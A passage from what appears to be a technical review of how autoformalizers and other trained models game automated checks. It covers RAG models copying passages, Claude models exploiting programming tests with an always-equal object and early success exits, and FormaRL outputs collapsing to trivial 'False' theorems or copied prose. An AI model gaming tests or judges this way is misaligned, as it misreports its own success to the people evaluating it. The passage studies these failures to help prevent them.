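A reward for faithfulness has already failed in a neighbouring field, retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question from passages returned by a search. A separate checker estimates whether the passages support each sentence of the answer, and the natural reward is the share of supported sentences. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can raise this share by copying from the passages. In samples from Qwen3.5-9B, sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

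Pham and colleagues trained this model on the reward with GRPO, the same kind of group-based reinforcement learning that FormaRL uses for autoformalizers. They also tried adding a KL penalty or a penalty on copying. The results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, were as follows (all in per cent, apart from the word count):

| | No training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with copying penalty |
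|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Copied text | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 |
| Matches reference answer | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |

Plain training produced short, copied answers. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its old level, but the model refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences, meaning ones the checker would accept based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Penalising copying made the model refuse most questions. Each penalty prevented only one of the easy ways to earn the reward.

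Their method gives credit to a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, and if the passages support it but the question alone does not. It also compares sentences with each other, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, so a copied sentence in a successful answer gains as much as a well-supported one. Across four models and five sets of questions, the new reward lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% at the median and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. The models did not learn to copy just below the threshold for detection. But the copying test only matches words, so a close paraphrase counts as original. The results are also limited to models with at most 9 billion parameters.

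Weak formal statements raise a score in much the same way as copied and empty sentences. A translation that ends in `True`, or that assumes its own conclusion, contains less that could be wrong, so it scores well on a check that looks only for errors. For those sentences, the remedy was to reward the content that the model was supposed to supply. This is harder for formal statements, because text matching doesn't measure how much a theorem claims. Testing whether a prover can derive the statement from `0 = 0` is closer to the test for empty sentences, but it stops working once provers are strong.

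### Tests, judges and proof checkers

In programming, as in formal mathematics, a machine decides whether the output passes. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), taught Claude models some ways of cheating on programming tests and then rewarded the models for passing, which reinforced the cheats. One cheat returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so any comparison with the right answer succeeds. Another ends the program with the exit code for success before a test can fail. The experiment shows that training will reinforce a cheat the model already knows, but it doesn't measure how readily a model invents one.

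Ending the program early makes the test software report a false pass. Something similar could happen in Lean if a developer's script relied on an exit code or a printed message, and tools such as comparator exist to prevent it. The object that equals everything more closely resembles a bad formal statement, because Python carries out the comparison correctly but the comparison no longer means what the tester intended. An autoformalizer can change a theorem's meaning in the same way whenever it also writes the definitions the theorem uses, as with `AttainsMax`.

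A program can pass a test suite and still fail on inputs the suite doesn't cover, whereas a proof covers every case of its statement. If the statement is fixed in advance and the kernel is sound, every proof the kernel accepts is a correct proof of that statement, however long the prover searches. A judge's verdicts on translations are a learned approximation, so more search can find mistranslations that the judge accepts.

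The kernel accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated statement every time, so checking the proof again won't expose the mistranslation. Keeping the trained model close to its initial version doesn't help the kernel detect it either. The error arises when a person or model writes the formal statement, and training an autoformalizer to produce statements that provers can prove can reward such errors.

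## Choosing, filtering and repairing translations by score

Selecting translations by score can fill a dataset with mistranslations even if nobody trains the autoformalizer or the judge. This can happen when a developer tries several translations of each problem and keeps one that passes, or revises a translation until it passes.

### Eight chances to pass a judge

Huang and colleagues measured how often FormaRL's judge makes mistakes. For correct translations they used the formal statements in miniF2F and ProofNet. For wrong ones, they had a language model spoil correct statements by adding, removing or altering a condition or conclusion. They tried three models as the judge:

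| Judge | miniF2F: correct accepted | miniF2F: wrong rejected | ProofNet: correct accepted | ProofNet: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.29% | 92.22% | 78.59% | 79.68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.52% | 98.57% | 76.82% | 93.53% |
| GPT-4o | 84.22% | 97.95% | 72.51% | 90.84% |

DeepSeek-V3 supplied most of the rewards during training, and Qwen2.5-7B scored the results.

Suppose an autoformalizer writes eight translations of a ProofNet problem, all of them wrong. If Qwen2.5-7B's eight verdicts are independent, it rejects all eight with probability $0.7968^8 = 16.25\%$, so at least one wrong translation passes 84% of the time. Huang and colleagues report the same 16.25%, and 52.31% for miniF2F. The stricter DeepSeek-V3 would still accept at least one wrong translation on 41% of such ProofNet problems.

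The 84% figure is best read as an upper limit, because real verdicts are not independent. Eight translations of one problem often share a mistake, and a judge that catches it once will probably catch it again. If all eight verdicts were always the same, the chance of a wrong translation passing would stay at 20%. In an intermediate case, a judge catches every error on half the problems and misses 40.64% of errors on the other half. Its average miss rate is the same as Qwen2.5-7B's, but a wrong translation passes on 49% of problems.

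Extra attempts almost eliminate the opposite mistake. Qwen2.5-7B rejects a faithful ProofNet translation 21% of the time, but under the same assumption it would reject eight faithful ones in a row only about four times in a million. A judge that is fairly strict about single translations therefore becomes very lenient when a problem passes if any one of its eight translations is accepted.

Huang and colleagues responded by using only the compiler to choose among attempts. For each problem, they send the judge only the first translation that compiles. The autoformalizer still gets eight or sixteen attempts at writing valid Lean, but the judge has only one chance per problem to accept a wrong translation. The drawback is that a problem counts as a failure if its first compiling translation is wrong, even if a later one is right.

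### Passing and coming first

Whether extra attempts make a dataset worse depends on what the developer keeps. Take 100 easy problems, on which 60% of an autoformalizer's translations are faithful, and 100 hard ones, on which none are. All translations compile, and the judge has Qwen2.5-7B's error rates on ProofNet. The expected results are:

| | Kept, easy problems | Kept, hard problems | Wrong share |
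|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 55 | 20 | 38% |
| Eight attempts, keep all that pass | 442 | 163 | 38% |
| Eight attempts, keep one per problem | 100 | 84 | 54% |

With a pass-or-fail check, more attempts don't change the share of passing translations that are wrong. On the easy problems, that share is 15% in every row. But when only one translation is kept per problem, more attempts raise the overall wrong share, because the dataset comes to cover most of the hard problems, whose translations are all wrong. The developer sees coverage rise from 76 problems to 184, but 70 of the 108 added problems have a wrong translation.

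Choosing the translation with the highest grade is riskier than accepting any that passes, because it also selects among translations that are already good enough. Suppose 60% of translations are faithful, and the judge gives 10 out of 10 to a tenth of these and 9 to the rest. Another 2% contain an error that the judge always overlooks, and get a 10. Everything else gets 8 or less. Picking at random among translations with at least 9 gives a wrong one 3% of the time, however many attempts there are. Picking the highest grade gives a wrong one 12% of the time with eight attempts and 25% with a hundred.

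Selection can still improve the output overall. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) discarded translations that did not compile and used agreement among the rest to choose one. This raised accuracy on ProofNet by up to 18.4 percentage points. A translation that doesn't compile cannot be faithful, so the first step removes only failures. Agreement is a weaker signal because translations can share a mistake.

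### Repairing until Lean accepts

Zhang and colleagues studied repair by running their GPT-5.2 agent on the 227 textbook statements with every combination of three tools: first drafts from the autoformalizer Herald, searches of Mathlib and the web, and the Lean compiler's error messages. When the agent had the compiler, a run normally ended as soon as Lean accepted the statement, or after 24 steps. The prompt also told the agent to check the statement's meaning, but the program running it enforced only that the statement compiled. The two judges graded the final statement and took no part in the repair.

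The compiler's messages raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points, averaged over the settings of the other tools. Statements that the judges accepted made up 27.2 of those points, and statements that they rejected made up the other 22.1. When error messages were the agent's only tool, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. Repair nearly tripled the number of good translations, but the number of compiling statements nearly quadrupled, so counting only those would overstate the improvement. Some of the rejections, perhaps a fifth, were the judges' mistakes.

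When Zhang and colleagues gave the model search as well as the compiler's messages, the compile rate fell by 5.1 points, and the share of statements that compiled but failed the judges fell by 8.1. The accepted share rose by 3.1 points, within the margin of error. A likely reason is that a search shows the model what Mathlib's definitions mean, whereas an error message shows only what Lean rejects.

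Long runs ended with a faithful statement much less often than short ones:

| Steps in the run | Accepted, with compiler messages | Accepted, with other tools only |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 82.9% | 34.5% |
| 3–5 | 68.3% | 38.5% |
| 6–9 | 62.8% | 29.1% |
| 10–12 | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| 13–18 | 42.0% | 28.8% |
| 19–24 | 11.5% | 18.9% |

The last row makes repair look worse than it is, because the percentages include runs that never produced a compiling statement (111 of the 908 runs with compiler messages). If all 111 were in the longest group, the judges accepted about 39% of the statements in that group that did compile. Harder statements also take more steps, so the extra steps may not have caused the errors. Even so, the table gives reason to check a translation that compiled only after many repairs more closely than one that compiled at once.

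The results also depend on which model runs the repair agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 75.8% of statements compiled and the judges accepted 64.8%. With GPT-5.2, 87.2% compiled and the judges accepted 57.7%, so a developer who chose between the two by compile rate would have picked the less faithful one. Newer models leave little to repair at textbook level. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements to compile in a single attempt without tools, though both may have seen the textbooks in training.

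### How an extra check can let more errors through

The obvious remedy is to put a judge inside the loop. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) work out when this helps and when it hurts in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*.

Consider a loop that goes through a series of candidates and returns the first one that passes all its checks. On a share $c$ of problems it returns a correct translation, and on a share $w$ it returns a wrong one. Xu and colleagues call $w$ the pass-but-wrong rate. A developer now adds a check. Of the translations that the loop used to return, the new check rejects a share $f$ of the correct ones and passes a share $m$ of the wrong ones. If the candidates stay the same, the new pass-but-wrong rate $w'$ satisfies

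$$m\,w \;\le\; w' \;\le\; w + c\,f.$$

The lower bound holds because the loop still returns every wrong translation that the new check passes. The upper bound allows for new errors. Suppose the first candidate for the square-root inequality is faithful, but the new check wrongly rejects it as incomplete. The loop then moves on to a candidate that has the extra hypothesis `a = b` and passes all the checks. With $c = 70\%$, $w = 10\%$, $f = 10\%$ and $m = 30\%$, the new rate is between 3% and 17%. A check that is usually right can therefore increase the number of wrong translations, unless it never rejects a correct one.

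False rejections can also lead a repair loop to turn a correct draft into a wrong one. A loop that stops when a draft passes will revise a correct first draft only if some check wrongly rejects it, so the share of problems on which a correct first draft ends up wrong is at most the share on which a check rejects a correct first draft. The loop may then keep a harmful revision because no check covers what changed, because the relevant judge misses the change, or because the loop puts fixing compiler errors ahead of preserving meaning. Xu and colleagues' loop, for example, keeps any revision that removes a class of compiler errors, even if a judge finds new faults in the meaning.

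They tested the theory with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the translator and GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, allowing up to five revisions. Two of their datasets were ProofNet and miniF2F, in Lean. The others contain reasoning in everyday language, which they translated for the proof assistant Isabelle: e-SNLI has explanations of why one sentence follows from another, and ProntoQA has artificial logic puzzles. One judge check compares each formal statement with its source sentence, and another looks for claims in the source that the translation has left out. A separate judge outside the loop scored the final outputs. The table gives the false rejection rate and then the false acceptance rate, in per cent:

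| Judge | ProofNet | miniF2F | e-SNLI | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement check | 0.6 / 73.3 | 5.3 / 9.8 | 6.8 / 24.7 | 4.6 / 0.0 |
| Coverage check | 0.3 / 100 | 0.4 / 10.6 | 47.5 / 100 | 0.0 / – |
| Final judge | 2.9 / 72.1 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 16.4 / 39.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

These are rough estimates, since people labelled only 25 drafts per dataset. Each false acceptance rate of 100% is based on a single bad draft. The 73.3% rate is based on 13 bad drafts and includes a correction for how the team picked the sample. Without the correction, it is 46%. Either way, the statement check missed far more errors in undergraduate mathematics than in contest problems, so a judge's reliability on one dataset is weak evidence of its reliability on another.

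The final judge's leniency on ProofNet also casts doubt on how much the loop improved the translations there. By that judge's count, revision corrected 32.1% of ProofNet problems, but human annotators found only 2 corrected in a sample of 25. The two figures are not directly comparable because the sample included extra problems on which the judges disagreed, but the gap is large. The final judge was also the model that wrote the translations.

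Damage to correct drafts was rare in Lean. The final judge found none on ProofNet and 0.3% on miniF2F, compared with 3.7% on e-SNLI, where the checks wrongly rejected about a third of all first drafts. In one e-SNLI case, a revision meant to fill a gap in the reasoning added the premise that someone was human, which the source had not stated, and the statement check did not flag it. In the revisions the loop kept, every new fault that the statement check flagged came from a step aimed at fixing something else. About half of those steps targeted type errors, and the rest targeted syntax or gaps in the reasoning.

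Xu and colleagues then removed one check at a time, after writing down what they expected to happen. Each cell gives ProofNet and then e-SNLI, in per cent of problems:

| Check removed | Passes the remaining checks | Passes but wrong | Faithful by the final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 / 50.3 | 9.0 / 10.7 | 75.6 / 63.3 |
| Statement | 88.1 / 84.7 | 15.2 / 28.0 | 73.6 / 62.0 |
| Coverage | 81.9 / 56.0 | 9.7 / 11.0 | 76.0 / 64.0 |
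| Reasoning chain | 88.8 / 64.3 | 30.4 / 13.0 | 60.4 / 66.0 |
| Type errors | 87.4 / 50.3 | 28.4 / 10.3 | 61.2 / 62.3 |

None of these runs contradicted a prediction. Without the statement check, many more wrong translations passed, but the number of faithful ones barely changed. The check therefore worked mainly as a filter, keeping wrong translations from counting as finished but doing little to repair them.

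The reasoning-chain check had opposite effects on the two datasets. On ProofNet, it mostly relays errors that Lean reports, such as names Lean cannot find, and these are never false alarms. On e-SNLI, a language model makes every decision and rejects many correct drafts. Removing the check there raised the share of problems that passed by 14 points and the pass-but-wrong rate by only 2.3 points.

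Given the statement check's estimated error rates on ProofNet, the bound implies that adding this check to the others should give a pass-but-wrong rate between 11.1% and 15.6%. The measured rate in these runs was 9.0%. This does not refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the candidates stay the same, while a real loop writes different revisions when it gets different feedback. The small sample behind the error rates could also explain the difference. For a developer, the bound is more useful as a warning about false rejections than as a forecast.

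### Choosing translations by their probes

Mohammad and Sheikh use their probes, the smaller claims that should or should not follow from a statement, to choose translations as well as to check them. In their method, faithfulness-guided decoding, the autoformalizer writes several candidates, and the system scores them with the probes and returns the best. If candidates score badly, the autoformalizer can try again with a failed probe as a hint. The share of unfaithful outputs fell from 19.4% to 10.3% with four candidates and to 8.7% with eight. Without hints, the share levelled off at about 14%, so much of the improvement came from these repairs. In describing the experiment, Mohammad and Sheikh do not say how they labelled the new translations. If they used the probes to help label them, the true improvement could be smaller.

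They also prove a guarantee for the probes. If each probe independently exposes an error with probability at least $\alpha$, then $k$ probes all miss it with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^k$. For altered types they estimate $\alpha$ at 0.31, so eight probes miss such an error about 5% of the time. (This assumes that the prover settles every probe, which it does not always do.)

The proof assumes the statement is fixed before anyone draws the probes. Faithfulness-guided decoding uses the probes to pick the statement, which makes a miss more likely. If all four candidates have altered types and the misses are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one candidate passes all eight probes, and the system then returns an unfaithful statement with a perfect score. With eight candidates, the chance is 34%. Keeping the risk below 1% takes 13 probes for a single statement and 17 for the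 best of four.

Hints weaken the guarantee more. Once the autoformalizer has seen a probe, it can write a statement that behaves correctly on that probe but is still wrong, so passing that probe is no longer independent evidence. Fresh probes for the revised statement would restore the bound, as long as the autoformalizer could not predict them.

Some errors, such as replacing groups with monoids, have $\alpha = 0$, and no number of probes will catch them. Mohammad and Sheikh's broader theorem, about recognising every faithful translation of a source, assumes that the autoformalizer never makes such errors. Choosing by score favours translations with these errors because they keep a perfect score, while a faithful translation can lose points when the prover runs out of time, which happens on about 7% of the claims it could otherwise prove.

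### Answers that the source does not contain

Many contest problems ask for a value, but a Lean theorem has to make a claim. Asked to translate "Find the least value of $x + 1/x$ for positive real $x$", an autoformalizer can put an answer into the theorem:

```
theorem least_value :
    IsLeast {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ y = x + 1 / x} 2 := by
  sorry
```

If nobody has given the autoformalizer a solution, the 2 at the end is a guess. A wrong guess makes the theorem false, while a right one makes the problem easier because the prover no longer has to find the value. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) call this answer leakage in *Sage*. They tested systems on 300 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, of which 98.7% are questions. Without access to solutions, systems that translated each problem in one step leaked an answer 70.9% of the time.

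Their own system, Sage, leaked an answer 2.7% of the time. It first rewrites the question as a claim that leaves the answer open, then translates it, and then revises the result until it compiles and a judge approves. For the example above, the claim would be that some least value exists:

```
∃ m : ℝ, IsLeast {y : ℝ | ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ y = x + 1 / x} m
```

Leaving the answer open has its own risk. "Find all $n$ with property $P$" could become the following statement, in which `P n` means that `n` has the property:

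```
∃ S : Set ℕ, S = {n | P n}
```

A prover can prove this by setting `S` to the right-hand side, without finding a single `n`. Hirtz and colleagues know of this problem, and Sage is meant to steer translations towards forms that force the prover to produce a real answer.

Leakage can occur without optimisation, because it comes from the mismatch between questions and theorems. But a score that ignores leakage does nothing to discourage it, and guessing the answer makes a translation look more complete. Whether a leaked answer counts as unfaithful depends on the translation's purpose. Most benchmarks for provers include the final answer in the formal statement, and *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this convention "Easy Mode". When someone who knows the answer puts it there, the statement is at least true.

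For 73.3% of the Omni-MATH problems, at least one of Sage's four attempts compiled and satisfied a judge, compared with 42.0% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2, an autoformalizer trained for the task. This judge was different from the one inside Sage's loop, so Sage had not already passed the same test. With a single attempt, Sage's rate was 50.3%. The other 23 points came from the extra attempts, and they include both better translations and translations the judge accepted by chance, in unknown proportions.

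### Trying again until the checks pass

Training pipelines combine all these forms of selection. Meituan's LongCat team describes one in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a paper about a 560-billion-parameter model that both translates and proves theorems. An autoformalizer writes several translations of each problem, and the pipeline keeps every one that compiles and passes a consistency judge. If none pass, the autoformalizer revises the one with the fewest reported errors, using feedback from both checks, until a version passes. The hardest problems therefore get the most attempts, and their passing translations are also the most likely to be wrong.

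The pipeline then selects among the translations by whether the prover can prove them. The prover works on one passing translation of a problem and tries others in later rounds. The team does this to vary the training data and make a proof more likely, but it also favours weakened statements. Suppose a problem has four passing translations. Three are faithful, and the prover proves each of them 5% of the time. The fourth is weakened, and the prover proves it 90% of the time. If the prover tries them in random order and stops at the first success, 91% of the proofs it finds will be of the weakened statement.

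A final test that uses the same checks will not reveal these errors. Suppose a benchmark counts a ProofNet problem as solved when any of eight translations compiles and passes a check by Qwen2.5-7B. An autoformalizer whose translations all compiled but were all wrong could score as much as 84%. If the same Qwen check had also filtered the training data, the score would partly measure how well the autoformalizer had learned to pass it.

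Huang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Hirtz and colleagues all used a separate judge for their final evaluations. This helps only where the two judges make different mistakes, and judges from different companies may make the same ones. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted the translation that implicitly assumed absolute convergence.

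## Rewarding an autoformalizer with a score

Reinforcement learning, unlike filtering and repair, makes the autoformalizer itself more likely to write translations that score highly. Because each round of training builds on the last, a kind of mistranslation that the judge accepts can go from rare to being the model's usual output.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of the systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In FormaRL, which uses GRPO, a translation's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below the mean of its group. Each update makes every token of a translation more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

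If the reward is 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group passes, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\hat A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A passing translation has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but only 0.38 if seven pass. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. These tend to come from hard problems, where a pass is also more likely to be the judge's mistake.

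For each token, the update tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, there is nothing to gain from raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one update. But the limit starts afresh with each update, and 26 increases of 20% multiply a probability by more than 100. A KL penalty can limit the total change, but Huang and colleagues left it out of FormaRL.

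Suppose an autoformalizer writes a certain mistranslation of a problem 1% of the time, and the judge accepts no other output for that problem. Using the judge to choose among eight attempts returns the mistranslation about 8% of the time. Rewarding the autoformalizer with the judge's score during training can raise the rate to nearly 100%, and the network may make the same kind of error on other problems.

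A model has to find a loophole before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines this for judges that grade answers to questions. When the researchers deliberately made a judge exploitable, the model learned the exploit over roughly 300 rewarded uses. The number will differ for Lean, but the result suggests that short training runs can miss loopholes that longer ones would find.

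### FormaRL with one check and with two

FormaRL rewards a translation only if it passes both the compiler and the judge. To see whether both checks were necessary, Huang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each check alone and with both, then tested it on ProofNet:

| Reward | Compiles | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% |
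| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% |

Neither of the models trained on one check produced a single translation that passed both. With only the compiler, the model learned to write the same kind of statement whatever the problem:

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The problem was to prove that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The formal theorem's name mentions the real part instead, and the theorem states only `False`. Once every translation in a group compiles, every advantage is zero, so the reward would not steer the model away from this answer.

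When the judge was the only source of reward, the model copied natural-language text from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted three-quarters of the outputs, even though its instructions were to reject statements in a "weird format".

A similar failure occurred with a reward based on back-translation. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) rewarded an autoformalizer for how closely the back-translation of its output resembled the source, without checking whether the Lean compiled. GRPO raised the average similarity on held-out problems from 0.51 to 0.67. But some outputs looked so much like ordinary language that the back-translator repeated the source word for word, which earned a perfect reward. Shebzukhov doesn't report how often this happened. The final evaluation used the same back-translator and would have counted these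 cases as successes. The autoformalizer became slightly worse at predicting reference translations, the only measure that didn't depend on the back-translator.

In FormaRL, the judge rejects `False`, which would compile, and the compiler rejects copied prose, which could pass the judge. A model could still have tried to pass both checks by writing a trivial theorem and putting the source text above it in a comment, which Lean ignores. Huang and colleagues prevented this by removing comments before the judge read the translation.

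### Where FormaRL's gains came from

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming. After training on 859 problems without reference translations, its accuracy on ProofNet rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. Accuracy here means the share of translations that compile and that the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepts.

All 371 ProofNet problems were among the 859 used in training, so the ProofNet result partly measures practice on the same problems. A better test is uproof, a new collection of problems from 14 university textbooks. On 1,000 of these, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 9.6%. Supervised training on 25,200 pairs of informal and formal statements brought the same model to 7.5%.

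Most of the gain came from writing Lean that compiles. On ProofNet, the compile rate rose from 6.73% to 35.58%, while the share of compiling translations that the judge accepted rose from 60% to 73%. On uproof, the compile rate rose from 3.7% to 18.6%, and the accepted share of compiling translations fell from 65% to 52%. (The 65% is based on only 37 compiling statements, probably for the easiest problems.)

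Training can also make a model's attempts less varied. Huang and colleagues applied FormaRL to RAutoformalizer, an autoformalizer already trained on 243,000 pairs. On uproof, its compile rate for a single attempt rose from 14.1% to 20.1%, but the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts compiled fell from 65.2% to 53.4%. If attempts become more alike, they are also more likely to share a mistranslation.

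### Did the trained model exploit its judge?

FormaRL used language models as judges in both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned to fool them would appear to have improved. Huang and colleagues checked for this by manually reviewing 100 samples from their trained model and 100 from RAutoformalizer without FormaRL. These are the shares of compiling translations that each accepted:

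| | Manual review | Qwen2.5-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with FormaRL | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 points |

The judge's scores were about equally generous for both models, and Huang and colleagues concluded there was no evidence of reward hacking. The review does rule out a collapse like those with a single check, because the human ratings would then have been close to zero.

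The review can't rule out a moderate amount of hacking. With samples of this size, the change in the judge's overstatement from 12.4 to 11.6 points has a margin of error of at least 9 points, so FormaRL could have made the overstatement 8 points worse without the review showing it. The percentages can't be simple counts out of 100, so it isn't clear exactly how the review worked.

Equal differences can also hide a less reliable judge, because the trained model wrote fewer unfaithful translations for the judge to accept by mistake. If the judge accepted every faithful translation, it also accepted 12.4 of every 75 unfaithful translations by RAutoformalizer (17%) and 11.6 of every 61.2 by the trained model (19%). If it instead rejected 21% of faithful translations, as it did with ProofNet's reference statements, it accepted 24% and 33% of the unfaithful ones. Differences this small could be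 due to chance, but hacking would produce differences in the same direction.

RAutoformalizer is also a different model with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reviewing the same model's translations before and after FormaRL would have isolated that effect.

The review was also limited because it tested Qwen2.5-7B, while DeepSeek-V3 had supplied the rewards. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by having three judges score another model trained with FormaRL, based on DeepSeek-Math-7B. On uproof, its lead over RAutoformalizer was 2.4 points according to Qwen2.5-7B, 1.1 according to GPT-4o and 0.3 according to DeepSeek-V3. A model that had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3's weaknesses should have had its largest lead with that judge, so this is good evidence against that kind of hacking, though all three judges could still miss the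 same errors. By DeepSeek-V3's scores, the model was also barely better than RAutoformalizer on new problems.

The training run was also short. With 859 problems, four translations per group and three passes through the data, the model produced about 10,300 translations. If the model needs 300 rewarded uses to learn an exploit, an exploit that the judge always rewarded would have had to appear in about 3% of those translations. In a longer run, the model could learn much rarer exploits.

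Manual review would have been more revealing for a model trained against a weaker judge. Huang and colleagues trained such a model, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge instead of DeepSeek-V3. On uproof, its compile rate was 28.5%, compared with 18.6% for the model trained with DeepSeek-V3, and its accuracy was 11.7%, compared with 9.6%. But the judge accepted only 41% of its compiling translations, compared with 52% for the other model, even though the same judge had rewarded it in training. The weaker judge seems to have led the model to learn more about compiling and less about meaning. No human ratings are available to check how much of the 11.7% was faithful.

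### A translation from the trained model

Huang and colleagues print one translation from the model trained with both checks, for the problem about a holomorphic function with a constant imaginary part. With shorter names, it is

```
theorem f_is_constant {f : ℂ → ℂ}
    (h_holo : ∀ z : ℂ, ∀ U : Set ℂ, IsOpen U ∧ ∀ w : ℂ, w ∈ U →
      ∃ L : ℂ, ∀ z1 z2 : ℂ, z1 ∈ U ∧ z2 ∈ U →
        f z1 - f z2 = L * (z1 - z2))
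    (h_im : ∀ z w : ℂ, f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w)) :
    ∀ z1 z2 : ℂ, f z1 = f z2 := sorry
```

Neither hypothesis means what its name suggests, though the formalization looks like a serious attempt because it has a hypothesis for each condition in the source and the right kind of conclusion.

Because of the `∧` after `IsOpen U`, the first hypothesis requires every set of complex numbers to be open. The set containing only 0 is not open, so the hypothesis can never hold and the theorem is vacuous. The second hypothesis requires equal values of `f` to have equal imaginary parts. That is true of every function, so it doesn't force the imaginary part to be constant.

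Replacing the `∧` with `→` would make the first hypothesis satisfiable, but the theorem would then be false, because the non-constant function $f(z) = z$ would meet both hypotheses with `L = 1`. A prover would therefore succeed on the printed version and fail on the partly corrected one.

The example shows that a model trained with both checks could still write statements that look right but are vacuous. It doesn't show that the judge accepted one, because Huang and colleagues don't say whether this translation passed. The translation may not even have compiled, since Mathlib's name for the imaginary part is `Complex.im` rather than `Im`.

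### Partial credit

FormaRL gives no reward to a translation that passes only one of its two checks. In *Mathesis*, Yu and colleagues add the two results, so a translation earns one point for compiling and another if a judge finds it appropriate. They started from Kimina-Autoformalizer and used groups of 14 translations, with a KL penalty.

Adding the points lets GRPO learn from problems where no translation passes both checks, but it also reinforces mistranslations. Suppose one translation in a group of 14 compiles but has the wrong meaning, and the other 13 fail both checks. The translation that compiles gets an advantage of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. A fully correct translation in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between one point and two. Under FormaRL's rule, all 14 would earn zero and the group would have no effect.

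Yu and colleagues measured the results with LeanScorer, which, unlike the judge in the reward, breaks a problem into parts. On Gaokao-Formal, their benchmark of Chinese college entrance exam problems, 50% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's translations compiled, and 21% both compiled and passed LeanScorer. After GRPO, the figures were 88% and 45%.

An outside comparison found a much smaller improvement. Su, Zhang and Lyu (2026), in *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization*, tested the two autoformalizers on the same benchmark and used Gemini Flash 3 to compare each translation with a reference. About 84% of each model's translations compiled, and Gemini accepted 44.6% of Kimina's translations and 49.8% of those from Mathesis. Much of Mathesis's original lead came from Kimina's low compile rate, which did not recur in the new test. But in both evaluations a larger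 share of Mathesis's compiling translations passed, so the improvement in preserving meaning probably wasn't only an artefact of the reward.

Su and colleagues also trained their own autoformalizer with partial credit. Translations that failed to compile earned zero, and Gemini Flash 3 gave the rest a mark between 0 and 1 for agreement with the reference. A mark of at least 0.7 counted as a pass in the evaluation. The results before and after GRPO were:

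| | Compiles | Judge accepts | Accepted share of compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao-Formal, before | 61.8% | 41.0% | 66% |
| Gaokao-Formal, after | 77.6% | 51.4% | 66% |
| PutnamBench, before | 28.5% | 14.3% | 50% |
| PutnamBench, after | 47.9% | 23.6% | 49% |

Training produced many more acceptable translations, but a translation that compiled was no more likely to be acceptable than before. The additional compiling translations may have been for harder problems, in which case the autoformalizer got somewhat better at preserving meaning even though this share stayed constant. The same judge supplied the rewards and the evaluation, so if the autoformalizer had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, the last column would probably have risen. Su and colleagues did not check the judge against human ratings.

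The run with the highest reward scored lower on both benchmarks than a run trained on entirely new problems. About 30% of its training problems had already appeared in supervised training, and Su and colleagues suspect that the model earned easy rewards on them. The reward was misleading because of which problems it covered, whether or not the judge was accurate. Each condition had only one run, so the experiment needs repeating.

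One of the failures they print concerns a problem about how many regions $n$ great circles in general position make on a sphere. The answer is $n^2 - n + 2$. The translation left out the sphere and the circles:

```
theorem putnam_1964_b4 : ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
    (n ^ 2 - n + 2 : ℕ) = n ^ 2 - n + 2 := by sorry
```

The judge, which had the reference to compare with, gave it 0. A prover would have proved it immediately.

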